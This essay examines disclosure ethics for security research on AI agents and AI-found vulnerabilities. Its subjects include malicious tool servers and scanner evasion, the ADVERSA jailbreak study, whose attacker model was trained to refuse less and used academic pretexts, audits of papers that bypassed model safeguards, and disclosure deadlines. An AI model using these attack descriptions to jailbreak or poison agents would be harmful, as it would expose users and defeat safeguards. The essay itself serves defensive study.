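An attacker would still have to work out which of the analysis's 15,962 findings are exploitable, since not every suspicious line of code is. The proofs of concept would show this, but Kumar and colleagues kept them private. The main analysis programs were freely available before the paper, so a determined attacker could have done something similar without it. Kumar and colleagues don't say how many vulnerabilities they reported or how many the maintainers had fixed, so the remaining risk is hard to estimate.

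*Exposed by Design* came with two free programs. Petrel finds tool servers on the internet, and Corvus tests them for vulnerabilities. Anyone who runs both might find some of the 49 embargoed vulnerabilities without seeing an advisory. The case for releasing Corvus is still fairly strong, because people who run a server can test it themselves instead of waiting for a researcher. Petrel is harder to justify on these grounds because most people who run a server know where it is, although a large company may well have forgotten a few.

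Tools that write attacks raise the same question. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) studied jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a language model to produce something it should refuse. The targets were models on their own, not agents. Ordinary models were unreliable at writing the attacks, and GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of such requests in early trials, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a model to refuse much less often. This attacker held 15 conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four ended in a jailbreak.

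The paper and its public files omit the successful prompts and two of the five test goals. Owiredu-Ashley judged that the prompts' exact wording could help attackers without a comparable benefit to research, and offered the prompts to researchers on request. But the paper lists the release of the attacking model among its contributions, and that model can write more prompts. If attackers are held back because ordinary models won't help them, this model is probably more useful to them than four prompts that may stop working after the next update.

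In early trials, the model tended to stop pursuing its goal in conversations longer than about 15 turns and start thanking its target for being so thoughtful.

Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three vendors before publication. The successful prompts used familiar pretexts, such as academic research, so there was no new technical vulnerability to report. This argument is reasonable for the class of attack but weaker for the individual results. Anthropic no doubt knew that an academic pretext could sometimes work, but it may not have known that Claude Opus 4.6 would comply fully on the first attempt for two of the five goals. The decision not to tell vendors is also hard to reconcile with the decision to withhold the exact wording from the public. If the wording is useful enough to attackers to justify withholding it, it is probably useful to the vendors too, and sending it would have taken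 very little effort.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives a general reason to be careful with tools. It argues that autonomous attacking agents have sharply reduced the skill an attacker needs, and that nobody can predict how many people will use such an agent or how skilled they will be. It predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders in the short term. The argument applies better to a model that writes attacks than to Corvus, which runs a fixed set of tests, but whoever releases either program can no longer control who uses it.

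### Whether withholding a server protects anyone

Zhao and colleagues withhold the least. They promised to publish all twelve servers, and a program that generates more, once a venue had accepted their paper. The paper has no ethics section, so they don't explain this choice, but their results suggest an argument for it. They conclude that malicious servers are almost free to produce and that existing scanners don't provide enough protection. If so, withholding the servers would hardly hinder attackers, but it would deprive scanner makers of examples to test against.

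The generator works by combining ready-made parts. With ten tools and ten resources, which are the pieces of data a server offers, it could produce as many servers as there are ways to choose at least one of each:

(2¹⁰ − 1)² = 1,046,529.

The number is less alarming than it looks because all these servers would be built from the same 20 parts. A scanner that could detect all the hostile parts would also detect every server built from them.

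The low cost also depends on having the parts. In the researchers' own test, the generator drew on 37 hostile parts that somebody had to write first. An attacker who downloads the generator gets them for free. The finding that servers cost almost nothing therefore applies to an attacker who already has the generator, which is, if anything, a reason to withhold it.

However, writing a few short parts isn't much work, and an attacker may need only one that works. A capable AI model could probably write one from the paper's descriptions. Withholding the generator would likely delay unskilled attackers somewhat and skilled ones hardly at all.

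The evidence about scanners is also more mixed than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They generated 120 servers, ten for each category of attack, and ran two free scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, was made by Invariant Labs, the company that described tool poisoning. It caught four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The other, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the server's code. It caught more than half of the servers, including all ten in three of the categories.

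AI-Infra-Guard worked best when a server contained hostile code and worst when the danger was in subtly misleading text. It was also slow, and its results varied. Each server took about ten minutes to scan and cost about 50 cents. So the scanners missed a great deal, but at least one of them would have had a fair chance of catching an attacker who picked a server at random.

Scanner makers can use the malicious servers that their scanners miss to improve detection. Invariant Labs could learn a lot from the 116 that its scanner, mcp-scan, missed, and it can't easily collect them elsewhere because researchers have documented few malicious tool servers in real use. This is a good reason to give the servers to scanner makers, but researchers can do so privately. Antivirus companies have exchanged malware samples this way for decades, and there are few enough scanner makers for a researcher to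 write to each of them.

Private sharing also has drawbacks. A student with an idea for a better scanner may not be given the samples. Customers can't compare scanners on samples they don't have, so they must trust the makers' own figures. Harness developers would also go without the samples, even though the Cursor result shows that changing a harness's instructions can defeat some attacks. Attackers don't need the samples to improve their own work. Both scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them on a new server and keep changing the server until neither scanner flags it.

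Researchers could also publish a harmless version of the server. Antivirus companies have agreed that their programs will detect the EICAR test file, which is harmless, as a virus so that customers can check that the program is running. Similarly, the timetable server could make an agent write "penguin" in a log instead of forwarding email. A harness developer could still use it to see whether the agent obeys. But this protects people only if the harm is difficult to put back, and here an attacker might need to change only one sentence.

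A researcher with an adversarial server has good reason to withhold the ready-to-install version from the public but little reason to withhold it from people who build defences, though it is hard to identify those people.

### Access on request

When material is available on request, the paper's author makes this decision. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the two missing test goals to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't explain how to become one. An independent researcher has no special way to check a stranger's credentials. The easiest test is whether the person works at a well-known institution, but that would exclude many honest people, including other independent researchers.

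Researchers may also fail to honour the offer of access because they change jobs, lose files or ignore email. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Mirko Gabelica and colleagues asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that had promised it on request, and received it for about 7 per cent. The figure may be different in computer security.

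Without the withheld material, other researchers can't properly check the results. ADVERSA held only one conversation for each combination of goal and model, and the attacking model's wording was partly random. Its author warns that the jailbreak rates are therefore not reliable measurements of any model. Another team could repeat the experiment with new prompts, but if the results differed, nobody could tell whether the prompts or the models were responsible. A company that wanted to test its latest model against the original prompts would have to ask for them.

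The same applies to the twelve adversarial servers. Their success rates come from tests on 2025 models and harnesses. Anyone who has the servers can repeat those tests on current models and harnesses, but everyone else must build similar servers or rely on figures that become less relevant with every new model.

A university or an established security organisation could take over some of this work by storing the servers, checking applicants against published criteria, and continuing to answer requests after the researcher has moved on. It could also run the tests itself and return only the scores, so that the servers never leave its computers. This would cost money, and a leak would still expose everything at once, but access would at least follow a procedure instead of depending on one person answering email.

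### Proving that a finding exists

Withholding details also makes it easy to exaggerate. A company can announce that it has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and say it would be irresponsible to show them to anyone, which leaves readers unable to tell whether the claim is true.

Seventeenth-century scientists had a similar problem when they wanted credit for a discovery but weren't ready to publish it. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed his law of springs as an anagram, and gave the solution two years later. But an anagram can have several solutions, so a dishonest scientist could wait for someone else's discovery and look for a solution that fitted it.

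A cryptographic hash does the same job much better. A hash function is a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document or find two documents with the same hash.

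A researcher who wants to prove that she has a finding can use it like this:

1. She writes a full report of the vulnerability, including the proof of concept.
2. She calculates the report's hash and publishes only the hash.
3. After the vendor has released a fix, she publishes the report.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published report and check that it matches the earlier one.

If the hash of the released report matches the one a researcher published earlier, she must have had exactly that report at the time. When a report is short or predictable, a suspicious reader could guess its wording, calculate the hash of each guess, and look for a match. To make this hopeless, she needs to add a long string of random characters to the report before calculating its hash.

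Anthropic used this method for vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their vague descriptions make some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves to account, they published SHA-3 hashes of some vulnerabilities and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the underlying document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the vulnerability. For vulnerabilities reported on 7 April 2026, the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August.

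The hash for the unpatched virtual machine monitor has 56 characters, each with 16 possible values, so there are 2²²⁴ possible hashes. Someone who wanted to create two reports with the same hash and choose between them later would have to try roughly 2¹¹² documents, far more than any existing computer could.

Until Anthropic publishes the document, the hash shows only that some document exists, not that it describes a vulnerability. After publication, a match proves that the report existed when the hash was published, but other people still have to check that the vulnerability is real and as serious as Anthropic claimed. A company could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the documents that made it look good. The promise to reveal every document helps with this, because readers can count the hashes whose documents are still unpublished.

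Hashes are also not much use for a withheld tool server, because few people doubt that Zhao and colleagues built theirs, and scanner makers can't use a 56-character hash to test their scanners.

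## What security conferences require and what papers report

A researcher who withholds an attack from the public can still show it to a conference's reviewers in confidence. In computer security, conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other sciences. In a call for papers, each conference's organisers explain what authors should submit and why reviewers might reject it. In recent calls, they also ask authors what harm their work could do.

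Security conferences introduced these requirements partly because of past incidents. In one case, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, without their consent, to see whether they would accept it. In 2021 the developers banned the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew a paper about the experiment that a leading conference had already accepted.

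### The Menlo Report's four principles

Many conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the ethics of experiments on human subjects to computing, where a researcher can affect thousands of strangers without meeting any of them. Its four principles apply to the researcher with the malicious timetable server as follows.

Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, usually by asking for their consent. She should test the server on her own mailbox or those of volunteers who know what it does.

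Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing likely harms against likely benefits. She would have to estimate how many people could use a published server to defend themselves, and how many it would expose.

Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. If publishing an attack helps banks with large security teams but exposes dentists who have none, that counts against publishing it, even if total harm falls.

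Respect for law and public interest means checking what the law allows, being open about methods, and taking responsibility for the results. Openness can conflict with beneficence, because a full account of a researcher's methods may help attackers.

### The 2026 calls for papers

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), by Happe and Cito of TU Wien, compares the ethics rules of six security conferences. Of the six, USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Every 2026 submission needed an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. By default, the appendix had to include a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the research or its publication may affect, including the researchers, and describes the effects on each.

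Authors also had to list which harms they had mitigated and which they hadn't. They had to explain why they did the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it. USENIX warned them not to make a decision and then look for an ethical argument to support it, and reminded them that sometimes the right decision is not to publish. Approval from a university ethics board wasn't enough, and neither was copying the procedure of an earlier paper.

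USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability to the vendor as soon as they discover it. Reviewers could reject a submission if the authors hadn't yet done so and couldn't show that waiting was better for users.

*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* set more lenient rules. Papers had to include an ethics section, but it could consist of the word "None". The rules strongly recommended telling vendors before submission but let authors wait until the rebuttal, when they answer the reviewers' questions. In the second of the two 2026 rounds, papers were due by 13 November 2025 and rebuttals by 17 February 2026, so a vendor could hear about a vulnerability 96 days after the reviewers did. Final versions were due for immediate publication on 17 April, 59 days after the last day for telling vendors.

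IEEE S&P also has a research ethics committee, which examines papers that reviewers have flagged and can recommend rejection. But reviewers can't look up some of the best evidence that the authors told the vendor, because submissions must leave out full CVE identifiers, which could reveal who wrote the paper.

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section only for papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those that analyse real-world vulnerabilities. It refers authors to the USENIX rules for details.

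The table compares all six conferences. The entries for NDSS, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS are based on Happe and Cito, who found that EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in one or two sentences.

| 2026 conference | Ethics section | Stakeholders and harms | Mitigations | Telling the vendor | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Full analysis of both | Required, with a list of unmitigated harms | Before submission, unless authors justify a delay | Missing or inadequate statement, or unjustified delay in telling the vendor |
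| IEEE S&P | Required, but may say "None" | Harms in some cases | In some cases | By the rebuttal deadline | Serious ethical or legal concerns |
| ACM CCS | If the paper raises concerns | Risks and benefits, if the paper raises concerns | If the paper raises concerns | An example of a way to reduce harm | Missing section where one is required |
| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Benefits and harms | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Failure to address ethics sufficiently |
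| EuroS&P | No rule | Benefits and harms | No rule | No rule | Failure to address ethics sufficiently |
| AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Failure to address ethics sufficiently |

Happe and Cito describe these rules as expectations that have become policy, but USENIX may already be relaxing the strictest of them. In its preliminary call for 2027, it strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for the risky ones. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every submission and may reject a paper on those grounds.

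If anything, the other 2027 calls are becoming stricter. IEEE S&P will require all authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper. Those who develop new tools, including new forms of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm, a request that wasn't in the 2026 call. Under ACM ASIACCS's 2027 *Call for Papers*, papers that may raise ethical concerns should include an ethics appendix.

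### Pressure to release the attack

Conferences also ask authors to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper, so that other scientists can check the results. For 2026, USENIX required authors to provide artifacts with the submission and keep them public after acceptance, or explain why they couldn't. One acceptable reason was to stop attackers from using a method before defences were in place. In its separate call for artifacts, USENIX gave zero-day exploits as an example of what authors might withhold, and said it would reject papers that withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason.

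The exception works well for an exploit that a patch will soon make harmless. It is harder to use for an adversarial server, which no single patch makes harmless, and releasing the server is easier than arguing with a committee about withholding it. Zhao and colleagues promise to publish their twelve servers on acceptance, which is what such a rule requires by default.

CCS suggests providing partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts as a compromise. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers even the artifacts they won't make public, if they can. Readers would then know that someone independent had been able to examine the withheld material, which they can't learn from a published hash.

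### How Happe and Cito audited 54 papers

Happe and Cito wanted to know how current practice compares with the rules. They studied agents that break into computer systems rather than attacks on agents.

On 8 June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Because Scopus misses many preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, they searched again ten days later for papers that cited either of two early and influential studies. They screened 186 of these and added 19 that the first search had missed. The resulting 54 papers date from 2023 to 2026, and the main contribution of each is a working agent with test results. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve self-contained hacking puzzles.

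Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven dimensions. They derived ten from both the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules and added one of their own, whether the paper considers the effect of better models. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the papers using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

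Nine of the dimensions measure how fully a paper covers a subject. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders could use the agent.

| Subject | Full | Partial | None | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 | 17 | 17 | |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | |
| Weighing of good and bad consequences | 4 | 20 | 30 | |
| Dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | |
| Effect of better models | 2 | 7 | 45 | |
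| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 | 5 | |
| Review by an ethics board | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Telling vendors about new vulnerabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | |

The other two dimensions sort papers into categories. One concerns a model's safeguards, which make it refuse harmful requests. In nine papers (17 per cent), researchers bypassed the safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider. In another three, researchers chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers have come to see a bypass as a normal by-product of the work, not worth reporting. Three papers reported contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities the researchers had observed, but not about a bypass.

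The last dimension is what the researchers released. Twenty-one papers (39 per cent) came with public code, and six more printed the prompts that direct the attack. Four (7 per cent) reported withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 didn't mention availability.

### Recognising misuse and reducing it

Thirty-one papers (57 per cent) recognised dual use, but only eight (15 per cent) reported a concrete mitigation. Concrete mitigations were reporting a vulnerability to its vendor, reporting a bypass to the model's provider, restricting release for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to 33 per cent if general advice, such as hardening systems, also counts.

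By contrast, 91 per cent of the papers described some protection for the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. These measures keep the agent from attacking outside systems during the experiment, but they don't stop someone from downloading the code, removing the restrictions and using it in an attack.

The 15 per cent figure depends heavily on what authors chose to write down. All 23 papers that said nothing about availability count as having no concrete mitigation. If each had added a sentence saying that its code was being withheld for security reasons, the number with a mitigation would have risen from 8 to 31, the same as the number that recognised dual use, without any change in what researchers released.

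Happe and Cito describe a missing statement as a gap in reporting and don't accuse the researchers of anything. They also calculate a more charitable version, counting silence about the code as a precaution, general advice as mitigation, and protecting the experiment as recognising dual use. In that version, 96 per cent of papers recognise the danger and 70 per cent do something about it. The true gap probably lies between the two versions, since some of the silent researchers must have worried about misuse and others may not have got round to tidying up their code.

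Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether researchers follow them. Many appeared only as preprints or at smaller conferences, where these six conferences' rules wouldn't have applied.

Nobody seems to have audited papers that attack agents in the same way. Of the papers discussed so far, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, *Exposed by Design*, *MCP-in-SoS* and *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* all describe private reports to vendors or maintainers, compared with one of Happe and Cito's 54 papers. These four are a convenience sample, but the difference is probably real, because someone who attacks agents often finds a weakness in a named product and has a company to tell. An attacking agent mostly uses known techniques on practice machines, so its makers may have nothing new to report.

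The results on release might carry over better, because some papers that attack agents come with their tools too.

### Whether the rules will reduce harm

Happe and Cito predict that the 2026 rules will improve ethics statements but won't lead to much more mitigation, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing stakeholders and possible harms.

Judging by the written rules, their prediction looks right. Suppose a team builds an agent that breaks into practice machines using known techniques, and plans to put the code online. The experiment involves no human subjects for an ethics board to protect and no new vulnerability to report. Under USENIX's 2026 rules, the team must write the appendix, name the companies that would benefit and the potential victims, and admit that criminals could use the code. It can then list criminal use as an unmitigated harm and argue that the benefits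 are greater, which satisfies the rules without doing anything for the victims.

Reviewers could still reject the paper if they find the argument weak, so the outcome depends largely on how strict they are. Rejection is also a limited punishment, because both USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors post a preprint during review. By the time a reviewer objects to an attack, it may have been public for months.

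A more hopeful argument is that writing the analysis will make researchers notice harms and act on them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethical discussion in security papers is often insufficient, perhaps because authors don't realize what their work might lead to. If that is the reason, requiring the analysis should help.

The audit gives this argument only limited support. Of the papers that recognised dual use, 52 per cent offered at least general advice to defenders or some other countermeasure, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. For concrete mitigations, the figures were 23 and 4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Researchers who recognise a danger may already be more conscientious, and if so, making everyone else write about it wouldn't have the same effect. Of the 31 papers that recognised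 dual use, 24 reported no concrete mitigation, so lack of awareness can't fully explain why mitigations are missing.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, offers a precedent. In 2020 it began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, and a year later it replaced the requirement with a checklist. Happe and Cito see their results as similar to those of an earlier study of these statements, and conclude that a norm alone doesn't make researchers deal with harm.

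Researchers will soon be able to run a better test by scoring the papers from USENIX Security 2026, when the appendix was compulsory, and comparing them with the papers from 2027. They would have to check whether the code was online instead of relying on the papers' statements about it. Otherwise, the open-science rules would distort the result, because they make authors explain what they withhold, and a security reason counts as a mitigation even if the authors would have withheld the code anyway.

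### Happe and Cito's checklist

Happe and Cito also propose a checklist for papers about attacking agents. In summary, authors should:

1. include a titled ethics section;
2. identify several stakeholders and the effects on each;
3. weigh benefits against harms, and say why they continued the research and published it;
4. mitigate the harms or list those that remain, both in the laboratory and after release;
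5. describe concrete ways in which criminals could misuse the work;
6. consider how better models would change the analysis;
7. consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other people's systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet;
8. report new vulnerabilities to the vendors;
9. report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider;
10. tell defenders how to protect themselves against the tool.

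Most of these items come from the conference rules. Happe and Cito added the sixth and ninth items, the condition about the public internet, and the explicit demand for advice to defenders. The ninth and tenth are probably the most useful additions, since a team can't satisfy them just by describing a danger. The ninth also takes little work, because the team already has the prompt that worked and only has to send it to the provider.

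Surprisingly, the checklist has no item on whether a team will publish its code or who will receive it, even though Happe and Cito argue that closing the gap requires conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions. A team could cover this under the fourth item, but it deserves its own item because half of the audited papers released code or attack prompts.

The checklist would need some changes for papers that attack agents. The eighth item assumes that each vulnerability has a vendor, which may not be true of a malicious tool server that works on many companies' agents. The sixth item is harder to answer, because a better model makes an attacking agent more dangerous but may make a targeted agent more resistant. The targeted agent's owner may also trust a better model with more permissions, so an attack that still succeeds would do more damage.

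## Disclosure deadlines and how AI is shortening them

Conference rules mostly concern when a researcher tells the vendor. She or her employer usually decides how long the vendor then has before she publishes. For years the most common deadline was 90 days. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, and Anthropic both announced that they would move towards 30. Both said this was because AI has made it much faster to find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities.

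### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a harness bug that lets a web page bypass the user's approval of an agent's commands. Coordinated disclosure then has seven steps, and someone can delay each one.

1. The researcher reports the bug. She may be slow to do so if she has more findings than time to check them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had reached the maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without this check.
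2. The vendor acknowledges the report. A July 2026 guide by American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies sets a target of two or three business days for acknowledging and assessing it, according to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*. Some vendors never reply.
3. The vendor reproduces the attack. A vague report can hold this up, and so can an attack that works only some of the time.
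4. The vendor writes a fix. A volunteer may have no time, and a company may have to wait for a supplier.
5. The vendor releases the fix. It may hold the fix back for the next scheduled release, or for other vendors under the same embargo.
6. The vendor publishes an advisory, often with a CVE identifier, which someone else may have to assign. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, reported that GitHub used to take two or three days to do this and now takes three or four weeks. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days*, quotes him as saying that he has to release fixes with the identifier still pending.
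7. The researcher publishes the details. She can be late too. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that Anthropic had kept private beyond its own 90-day deadline.

After a fix is released, users still have to install it. Project Zero calls the time between release and installation the "patch gap".

Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck in its own reporting. Once bugs are reported, the biggest drop is between acknowledgement and the release of a fix. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports (71 per cent) but had released fixes for only 629 (12 per cent). Most of the reported bugs were probably still open, although some reports were recent, some of the unchecked ones may be mistaken, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

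The researcher controls only the first step, reporting the flaw to the vendor, and the last, publishing it. A deadline lets her publish even if the vendor has not finished the steps in between.

### Four policies compared

The following policies cover vulnerabilities that an organisation finds in other people's software or, in CERT/CC's case, that others report to it. They would apply to a bug in a harness or a tool server, but someone who finds a way to attack Anthropic's or OpenAI's own agents reports it under different rules.

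Short deadlines predate AI models that find bugs. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every vulnerability within 45 days, with or without a patch (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. CERT/CC also negotiates dates with vendors, and it may publish earlier or later if attacks are under way, the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or the fix requires changing an established standard.

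Project Zero negotiates much less with vendors and now wants to almost stop. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each one is fixed. Under its new "Full X" policy, it publishes each vulnerability X days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

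The old policy gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it. If a vendor released a fix on day 47, the details would come out on day 77. Under Full 90, they come out on day 90, so the change at first gives customers of fast vendors more time. Customers of a vendor that takes the full 90 days lose their 30 days.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions where a delay would help prevent very widespread harm, but the team has granted only five in 12 years, including those for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Under the policy, Project Zero will release the details of a vulnerability at once if someone else publishes it first, though Silvanovich's announcement makes this optional.

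Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines but allow some extensions. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the 90-day deadline will fall to 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, starting with those Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. It has also given maintainers 30 more days for serious bugs that are already overdue. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

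The policy is unclear about when Anthropic will publish details. Anthropic aims to share them at the deadline or when a patch is released, whichever is first, but it also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". Garrity pointed out the same conflict in an earlier version. Anthropic may mean to publish a short notice first and the full account later, but it should make that clear to maintainers.

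OpenAI has no fixed deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without it if, for example, the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently.

| Policy | Normal deadline | If attacks are under way | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Rare; five in 12 years |
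| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can be earlier | Unusually serious or trivial threats, changes to a standard, negotiated dates |
| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | Several, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days, with 7 more on request | 14 more days on request, longer for unusually complex fixes |

Not everyone has moved towards shorter periods. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), which the security company last revised in March, gives vendors 120 days.

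OpenAI and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about disclosure deadlines from AI's growing ability to find bugs. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left its deadlines open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. Anthropic reasons that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it won't stay secret for long. Both could well be right, so vendors may need more time even as giving it to them becomes more dangerous.

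Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether a bug's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm a bug does, not how likely attackers are to find it. This seems too strong, since attackers presumably look hardest for the bugs most useful to them. But Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe bugs means that if the vendor misses it, the most dangerous details come out first. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who lowers it from "high" to "medium" gains 15 days.

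### What a 90-day embargo assumes

A 90-day embargo makes sense if few other people will find the vulnerability in that time, nobody who knows about it will leak it, and the vendor needs most of the 90 days to write a fix. Withholding details for longer after the fix is released makes sense if attackers need a while to work out the vulnerability from the patch.

The first assumption is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose other people find the vulnerability independently and at random, at an average rate of *r* per day. The probability that nobody does so in *T* days is

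e^(−*rT*).

The table gives this probability for two illustrative rates.

| Length of embargo | One other finder a year | One other finder a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 60 days | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 45 days | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 30 days | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 14 days | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The rediscovery studies from 2017 imply that a vulnerability is rediscovered, on average, well under once a year. If 5.7 per cent of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year, as RAND estimated, about 99 per cent will get through a 90-day embargo without being rediscovered. If the figure is 20 per cent, the top of the range in *Taking Stock*, about 95 per cent will. Ninety days was a reasonable period on those figures.

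If other people find a flaw at an average rate of one a month, someone else will more often than not find it before even a 30-day embargo ends. To bring the chance of secrecy back to 95 per cent, the embargo could last only about a day and a half, which is too short for most vendors to do much. If rediscovery has become that common, no practical deadline can restore the secrecy that a 90-day embargo used to provide.

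But the formula counts every finder, and most of them may be honest. If only one in ten would use the vulnerability in an attack, and the rate is one finder a month, the chance that no attacker finds it during a 90-day embargo is about 74 per cent.

Some vulnerabilities probably also attract more finders than others. Suppose half of them attract two other finders a month, because current models spot them easily, and the other half attract none. The average is still one a month, but 90-day embargoes would hold about half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time. Ideally, a researcher would set shorter deadlines for bugs that are easier to find. She may not know which those are, although a bug that an ordinary model found on its first attempt is probably one of them.

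### Four cases from 2026

In the spring of 2026, the developers of React, a popular framework for building websites, released several security patches. The security analyst Himanshu Anand then used a language model to turn the changes into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced engineers used to need days for such work, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand's exploit could knock a site offline but not take it over, and he tried it on a test application of his own. He is an experienced professional, so a beginner might have taken much longer.

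Anand had also reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy things for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. That is about one report every four days. At that rate, a 90-day embargo would have practically no chance of holding. But this was an obvious and lucrative flaw on a public website, and Anand presumably mentions it because it was so extreme.

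An embargo on Dirty Frag, a Linux vulnerability, failed within hours. On 29 April, researchers published a serious related vulnerability called Copy Fail. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag within a day or so, and another researcher independently reported part of it nine hours after him. On 7 May, Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, but an outsider published the details the same day. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

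Accounts differ on how the outsider knew. The Decoder reports an independent discovery, while others report that someone noticed Kim's fix, which was already public, and realised what it was for. If the fix revealed the vulnerability, keeping it private until the distributors were ready might have prevented the problem, but with an independent discovery the embargo might have failed however carefully everyone had kept the secret.

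Kim's fix was public because many Linux developers treat a security bug like any other bug. They repair it in public as quickly as possible without drawing attention to it, and rely on attackers not noticing one important change among thousands. In coordinated disclosure, the fix usually stays secret until its release. Kim's embargo combined the two approaches, since anyone could read the fix and only its significance was secret. This was always risky, and it is riskier now that an attacker can cheaply have an AI model read every change.

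The third case suggests somebody may already be doing this. It involves cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist quoted by Willison, reported that his website received suspicious requests of the relevant kind within about ten minutes of developers publicly sharing a fix for the library. He added that a release within a week or two would normally be reasonable.

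The fix may not have prompted these requests. They tried a very common way of reaching private files, and automated scanners send such requests to websites all day. Showing that it did would require knowing how many arrived in the ten minutes before the fix. Madhavapeddy's other finding is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". That is even less information than the published descriptions that Fang and colleagues gave their agent in 2024. Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused the task.

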